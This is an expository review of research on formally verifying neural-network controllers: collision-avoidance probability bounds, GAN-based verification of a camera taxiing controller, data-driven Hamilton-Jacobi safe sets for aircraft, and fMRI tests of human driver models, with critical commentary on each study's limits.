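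On a simplified version, with the other aircraft always descending at 90 feet per second, stage 1 alone gave an upper bound of 1.0 on the collision probability, which rules nothing out. Splitting cells whose possible next cells had very different probabilities lowered the bound to 0.0305, and also splitting cells where the choice of advisory mattered lowered it to 0.0268. The final partition used 12 million cells, while a uniform grid of the smallest cells would have needed 236 million.

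Solving the full problem took about ten days on nine processor cores. With both aircraft in level flight, no advisory in force and 40 seconds to go, the probability of a near mid-air collision is below 0.0473. Over all starting states at 40 seconds, it is below 0.0605. The worst cell has both aircraft descending fast, with the other one about 660 feet below. In the cases plotted, the bounds stayed close to the estimates from 1,000 random simulations per starting point and never fell below them.

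Six percent is an upper bound on the probability of collision in the worst encounter, once that encounter is under way, rather than a collision rate per flight. The assumed motion is also fairly pessimistic. The aircraft responds a second late, and after receiving an avoidance advisory, it accelerates the wrong way 20% of the time. The other aircraft makes no attempt to avoid a collision. Each second, it is equally likely to accelerate up at an eighth of gravity, down at the same rate, or not at all.

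The guarantee depends on that model, in which a pilot who keeps making the same mistake for ten seconds is much rarer than in a real cockpit. It doesn't apply if such pilots are common. The method was useful even without a certificate, because early in the project it exposed an error in how the controller had been generated.

### Using generated images to verify a camera-based controller

The probabilistic method divides up the network's inputs, and Katz and colleagues say it won't scale to images. Another problem with image-based controllers is that nobody can write down the set of all pixel values that look like a runway, whereas a range of altitudes is easy to write down.

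Two months later, *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) proposed using a second network to represent that set. Katz, Corso and Strong contributed equally to the paper. The second network is the generator from a generative adversarial network (GAN), trained to make images that another network can't distinguish from real ones. Its inputs are the aircraft's sideways position and heading, plus two "latent" numbers that stand for everything else that changes the view, such as whether a center-line dash is visible. It outputs an 8 by 16 pixel image. Connecting the generator to TinyTaxiNet produces a combined network with four inputs instead of 128.

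The training data were 10,000 images from the flight simulator X-Plane 11, all from one 200-meter stretch of runway at Grant County International Airport. The researchers first trained a convolutional GAN, then trained a simpler network with four layers of 256 ReLUs to imitate it, because most verifiers require a network of that form.

They divided the aircraft's states into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. For each cell, they computed the smallest and largest steering angles the controller could produce over all the latent values, using the same eager splitting with DeepZ that they published as ZoPE a month later. The steering rule is φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ, where p and θ are TinyTaxiNet's estimates of position and heading error. They then used these angles in a model of an aircraft taxiing at 5 meters per second to find which cells the aircraft could reach next.

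The analysis shows that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway, within 10 meters of the center line, is guaranteed to stay on it if its heading error is reasonably small. The result is inconclusive for aircraft that start near the edge pointing outward, which probably have no time to turn. From any position on the runway with a heading error of up to 10 degrees, the set of reachable states shrinks within 16 seconds to a small region near the center and stays there.

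### Do the generated images cover the real ones?

The guarantee applies only to pictures the generator can make. Katz and colleagues acknowledge this limit. To measure it, they used the same optimizer to compute the distance from each training picture to the closest picture the generator can make. They define recall as the share of training pictures within a maximum distance chosen by the user. Changing one pixel from white to black counts as a distance of 1.

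This measure separated a good generator from a bad one. A version trained only to fool the second network had learned to draw little besides the gaps between the center-line dashes, and it scored clearly worse. For the generator used in the proof, the worst match was a picture near the edge of the state range, in which the runway's edge line was at a slightly wrong angle.

I'd want more than that before trusting the guarantee on a real runway, and a careful reader of the paper probably would too.

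Recall is computed on the pictures the generator was trained on, all from one stretch of simulated runway, so it doesn't measure how the generator would do in rain or at dusk. A small distance also doesn't ensure that the controller would steer the same way on the real picture as on its nearest match. The noise problem in ZoPE could close part of this gap. If the padding around the generated pictures were wide enough to include every training picture, the proof would cover those pictures too. The 2021 paper leaves combining generated images with noise to future work.

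Strong and his coauthors also narrowed the set of pictures after seeing their first results. The generator often produced flawed images when a latent number was close to −1 or 1, so they limited both numbers to between −0.8 and 0.8, which removed 36% of the latent square. They report that this did little harm to recall. Excluding flawed images doesn't matter if no camera would ever take them, but the proof doesn't cover any images from the removed region.

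Other researchers have applied the approach to driving scenes. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) uses a convolutional GAN distilled into a simpler network. Ladner and colleagues also describe the combined taxiing network as one of the test problems in the 2026 verification competition, where tools must prove that the network stays close to a piecewise linear approximation.

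The question of coverage remains open. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) built a generator whose extra inputs are physical quantities, so that a range of inputs corresponds to a range of real conditions. With 50,000 parameters, it reproduced unseen taxiing pictures slightly better than the 2021 generator with 232,000 (root mean square error of 0.0368 against 0.0407). But these pictures also came from a simulator, and Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their generator to the camera it replaces.

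## How to compute safe regions from data and test models of human drivers

The collision avoidance and taxiing proofs relied on a formula for how the aircraft moves. Engineers may not have an accurate formula for a new kind of aircraft, but they still need to know which speeds and angles are safe to fly. At Berkeley, Strong and Jason Choi worked on computing that safe region directly from recorded flights. Choi and colleagues published the main paper at the IEEE Conference on Decision and Control in December 2025. Their method replaces the Hamiltonian, the only quantity in a standard safety calculation that requires a model, with an estimate from data that can be too low but never too high.

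### Safe sets and the Hamiltonian

A vehicle's state x is a list of numbers, such as its airspeed and climb angle. When the operator applies a control u from an allowed set U, the state changes at a rate f(x, u), called the state velocity. Given a forbidden region, the safe set contains every state from which some choice of controls keeps the vehicle out of that region for a chosen time t. A stricter version also requires the vehicle to reach a target set within that time.

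Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes a safety value for every state, and the safe set consists of the states where this value is positive. The function g(x) is positive outside the forbidden region and negative inside it, like a signed distance to the region's edge. The safety value V(x, t) is the smallest g the vehicle encounters during time t under the best possible controls.

At t = 0 the safety value is just g(x). The program then lengthens the time in small steps Δ, on a grid of states:

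V(x, t + Δ) ≈ min { g(x), V(x, t) + Δ·H(x, p) }.

Here p is the gradient of V, which points in the direction where the safety value rises fastest, and H is the Hamiltonian:

H(x, p) = max over u in U of p · f(x, u).

This is the fastest rate at which any allowed control can raise the safety value. If it is negative, the safety value falls whatever the operator does.

The dynamics f enter the calculation only through H, so the program can't start without a model of f. One option is to fit a model to data and compute H from it, but an error in the model can make an unsafe state look safe.

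### Estimating the Hamiltonian from recorded velocities

Choi and colleagues use recorded data instead of a model of the dynamics. Each recording (xᵢ, uᵢ, vᵢ) gives a state, the control applied there and the resulting state velocity. They also assume that the dynamics have a Lipschitz constant L, meaning that under the same control, the velocities at two states differ by at most L times the distance between the states.

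To estimate H at a new state x, the program asks how well each recorded control would do there. Control uᵢ produced velocity vᵢ at xᵢ. At x it would produce something within L‖x − xᵢ‖ of that, and the worst case is a change directly against p. The program computes this worst case for every recording and keeps the best result:

Ĥ(x, p) = maxᵢ [ p · vᵢ − L‖x − xᵢ‖‖p‖ ].

Each term in the brackets is at most p · f(x, uᵢ), the true rate at x under control uᵢ. Since uᵢ is an allowed control, that rate is at most H(x, p), so the estimate never exceeds H.

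A lower Hamiltonian gives a lower safety value at each step, so every state that the program marks as safe is safe. The formal proof treats the calculation as a game in which one player picks a recorded velocity and an opponent then alters it by as much as L allows. The real system's behavior is one of the opponent's options, so the vehicle can always do at least as well as in the game. The recorded control that attains the maximum is also safe to apply.

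Suppose the recordings are velocities of +1 and −1, both at x = 0, and L = 1. At x = 0.3 with p = 1, the first guarantees a rate of at least 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and the second at least −1 − 0.3 = −1.3, so the estimate is 0.7. If the true system is velocity = u with |u| ≤ 1, then H = 1. The estimate is too low because the program has to allow for velocity changing with x, which it doesn't do in this system.

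A loose constant can shrink the safe set considerably. For example, if the forbidden region is everything more than 1 away from zero, the true safe set runs from −1 to 1. With L = 1, the program recovers all of it, because even in the worst case one of the two controls never moves the system outward. With L = 2, this is guaranteed only within 0.5 of zero. Farther out, either control could push the system outward in the worst case, so over a long period the computed safe set shrinks to about half of the true one.

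More detailed knowledge reduces this loss. Instead of a single constant, a user can supply a sensitivity matrix, which limits how much each component of the velocity changes with each component of the state. A known bound on the vehicle's velocities also helps where recordings are sparse. If part of the dynamics is known, the program can use the exact formula for that part.

Choi and colleagues first tested the method on polynomial systems with two states, two controls, and coefficients drawn at random from −2 to 2, for which they could work out the true Hamiltonian. They computed safe sets in four ways: with a tight sensitivity matrix, with the matrix doubled, with fewer recordings, and with a single constant. All four sets lay inside the true safe set. Tighter constants and more data generally gave larger sets, though size also depended on which states and controls the data covered.

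### Expanding the safe set by experiment

Flight testers face a circular problem, because they need data to find out what is safe and need to fly safely to collect the data. They usually start from a small region they trust and widen it gradually. Choi, Strong and their co-authors turned this practice into an algorithm:

1. Start with a target set in which a backup controller is known to keep the vehicle. This is the first safe set.
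2. Run short experiments from states near the edge of the current safe set. Inside the target, use the backup controller. Elsewhere, try any control while the safety value is comfortably positive, and switch to the computed safe control when it gets close to zero.
3. Add the recordings to the data and recompute the safe set.
4. Delete recordings that never gave the best result in the formula for Ĥ, then return to step 2.

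The vehicle can return to the target from every state in the current safe set without entering the forbidden region. The experiments therefore stay safe as long as the Lipschitz constant is valid.

They tried this on a simulation of the XV-15, an experimental tiltrotor aircraft whose rotors point upward to hover and swing forward to cruise. Its three states were airspeed, flight path angle and rotor tilt. They gave the program the tilt's response to its control, but treated the rest of the dynamics as unknown. The flight path had to stay within 15 degrees of level, and the minimum airspeed rose from 5 meters per second near hover to 50 in cruise.

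The first round had 50 experiments, and each of the next 19 rounds had 20. Each experiment lasted one second, for a total of 430 seconds of flight and 43,000 recordings, of which only 4,294 remained after the deletions. After 20 rounds, the computed safe set covered 51.6% of the volume of the true one. Every intermediate set lay inside the true set, and no experiment became unsafe.

Half the volume from seven minutes of data is a good result for a method with no aerodynamic model. But each round took about 40 minutes on a graphics card for a grid of nearly a million points. At 100 grid points per state variable, a vehicle with six state variables would need a trillion points. The time to compute Ĥ also grows in proportion to the number of recordings.

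Finding the Lipschitz constant is a more basic difficulty. Choi and colleagues say it can come from prior knowledge or the data, and for the tiltrotor they estimated the sensitivity matrix from flight data. But a finite set of recordings gives only a lower bound on the constant, since the velocity might change more sharply between them. If the assumed constant is too small, Ĥ can exceed H, and the proof no longer applies.

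### Noise and disturbances

The 2025 method also assumes perfect measurements and no outside disturbances such as wind. In June 2026, Bajelani and colleagues, including Strong, removed both assumptions. They widened the allowance around each recorded velocity from L‖x − xᵢ‖ to

L(‖x − xᵢ‖ + σₓ) + 2L_d·d + σᵥ,

where σₓ and σᵥ are the largest errors in the measured state and velocity, d is the largest disturbance, and L_d caps its effect on the velocity. The factor of 2 is there because a gust might have helped the vehicle during the recording and might hinder it next time.

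Many vehicles don't measure their state velocity directly, so the program estimates it from two successive states a time T apart. A short interval magnifies the measurement noise, and a long one misses changes in velocity along the way. If M is the highest possible velocity, the error is at most about ½LMT + 2σₓ/T, which is smallest at T = 2√(σₓ/(LM)). In a test on a simple system with a position and a speed, an interval of 0.36 seconds gave a larger safe set than 0.05 or 0.8. (The paper calls 0.36 the optimum, although its formula gives about 0.2 for the constants it lists.)

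More data can remove the loss due to disturbances that are simply added to the velocity, but not the loss due to measurement noise. The loss from disturbances disappears if the data include the best control at a moment when the disturbance helped as much as possible, because subtracting 2d from that recorded velocity gives the true worst case. In the same simple system, with disturbances but no noise, 500 short trajectories were enough for the computed set to match the true one.

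The second test returned to an aircraft taxiing at 5 meters per second. A simulated controller steered it using estimates of its sideways position and heading that could be wrong by up to 0.2 meters and 2 degrees. The aircraft had to stay within 10 meters of the center line and bring its heading to within about 6 degrees of the line's direction in 40 seconds. From 2,000 trajectories, the program computed a safe set that lay inside the true one but missed a noticeable part of it, mainly because the program assumed the worst possible estimation errors at every moment.

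This test used no camera or neural network. To apply the result to an image-based controller like the one in the 2021 taxiing study, someone would still have to prove that the network's errors stay within those limits. Bajelani and colleagues also derived the Lipschitz constants from the equations of motion, which a user without a model couldn't do.

### Doing without the Lipschitz constant

Two papers from November 2026 replace the constant with a probabilistic guarantee. Choi and Namhoon Cho, who both worked on the 2025 paper, co-wrote them without Strong.

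Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction*, use a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Once it has been fitted to the recordings, it gives an average prediction μ(x, u) of the velocity and an uncertainty that is small near the data and grows away from it. The new estimate is

Ĥ(x, p) = max over u in U of [ p · μ(x, u) − β·s(x, u, p) ],

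where s is the standard deviation of p · f(x, u). It considers every allowed control, while the 2025 version considers only recorded ones. The user chooses an acceptable risk, such as 10%, and the program sets β high enough that the computed set lies inside the true one with at least 90% probability.

On a random polynomial system with 50 recordings, the 2025 method recovered 11.4% of the true safe set. The newer Gaussian process method recovered between 57.0% and 92.4%, depending on how smooth it assumed the dynamics to be. On a system drawn from a Gaussian process, where the newer method's assumptions hold exactly, the 2025 method recovered 51.3% and the newer one 68.3% to 78.8%. Oh and colleagues gave the 2025 method a constant computed from the true dynamics, which favored it. However, they used its single-constant version, not the sensitivity matrix from the tiltrotor test, so the comparison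 probably overstates the newer method's advantage.

The probability is only as reliable as the smoothness assumption, which is also hard to check from a few dozen recordings. In the polynomial test, the computed sets were safe even though the assumption was wrong, but that is only one example.

The other paper deals with vehicles whose equations are known except for some physical parameters, such as the ratio of thrust to mass. Liu, Cho and Choi (2026), in *Data-Driven Hamiltonian Under Parametric Uncertainty*, applied this idea to a simulated lunar lander with six states, using 100 recordings. A grid would have been too large, so they trained a neural network to approximate the safety value. Of 1,000 simulated flights that started in the computed safe set, 981 stayed within the limits. The network made it possible to go beyond three states, but its approximation errors mean that the formal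 guarantee no longer carries over automatically. The initial guess for the unknown parameters was also centered on their true values, which made the problem easier.

### Comparing driver models with brain activity

Autonomous cars also have to predict what human drivers will do. Engineers normally judge a driver model by how closely it reproduces recorded driving, but a model can do this for the wrong reasons and then fail in an unfamiliar situation. In a 2024 study, Strong and colleagues also checked whether the quantities a model computes match activity in a driver's brain.

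Two people drove through a 2-by-3-kilometer virtual city while lying in an fMRI scanner, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. Using a steering wheel and pedals, they played taxi drivers, navigating to one destination after another among simulated cars and pedestrians. The researchers recorded 180 minutes from one driver and 110 from the other.

They then compared three models of how a driver follows the car in front:

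- The optimal velocity model picks a desired speed from the gap to the next car and accelerates in proportion to the difference from the current speed.
- The intelligent driver model has a fixed desired speed and a desired gap, which grows with the driver's speed and with how fast the cars are closing.
- Model predictive control plans a series of accelerations over the near future, applies the first and then plans again. Its plan minimizes a cost for getting too close, for departing from the desired speed, and for accelerating or braking hard.

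The first two models react to the present situation, and the third looks ahead. The researchers tuned each model to each driver and measured its errors on driving data not used for tuning. The table gives the average squared error for driver 1, then driver 2.

| Model | Position, whole straight segment (m²) | Position, four-second predictions (m²) | Acceleration ((m/s²)²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal velocity | 502, 1,335 | 18.8, 45.8 | 3.8, 7.1 |
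| Intelligent driver | 440, 1,179 | 13.9, 43.3 | 3.2, 6.8 |
| Model predictive control | 621, 1,164 | 13.2, 43.8 | 3.4, 6.3 |

Model predictive control and the intelligent driver model did about equally well on the two shorter-range measures. Over whole segments, model predictive control was the worst of the three for one driver and the best by a small margin for the other. Behavior alone gives little reason to prefer one over the other.

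For the brain comparison, the researchers used each model's inputs, intermediate results and outputs at every moment to predict the activity of each voxel, a small cube of brain tissue. The regression also included 34 other sets of features, such as motion in the scene and progress along the route, so that activity these explained better wouldn't be attributed to a driver model. On held-out data from both drivers, model predictive control explained more of the variation than the other two models. It did particularly well in regions involved in planning movements, directing the eyes, and coordinating vision with action.

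The model predicted activity in a visual motion area less well. Strong and his co-authors count this as evidence for the model, because the visual system probably doesn't compute how to control the car. Their reasoning is plausible, but the result would be stronger evidence if they had predicted it in advance.

One of the two objections they raise themselves is that earlier fMRI studies of driving had 20 or more subjects, while theirs had two. They reply that those studies recorded only 20 to 30 minutes from each person and lost detail by averaging across brains that differ in structure and function. They recorded roughly two hours of driving per person, plus four to six hours of other scans. This is a good defense of the results for these two drivers, but it doesn't show that other drivers' brains work the same way. *Control theoretical models for visuomotor control explains brain activity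 during naturalistic driving*, a conference poster from May 2024 by Zhang, Strong and colleagues, reports recordings from six people, with a preliminary analysis of two. It also describes model predictive control as the better match to behavior, which is more than the paper's figures support.

The other objection is that model predictive control produces about ten times as many features as the other models, which gives the regression far more ways to fit brain activity. The authors reply that the number of features is part of what each model proposes about the brain, and that they plan to study its effect. This leaves the objection largely unanswered. Testing on held-out data guards against fitting noise, but a large set of features may still predict brain activity for reasons unrelated to planning. A reactive model expanded to the same number of features would have been a fairer comparison.
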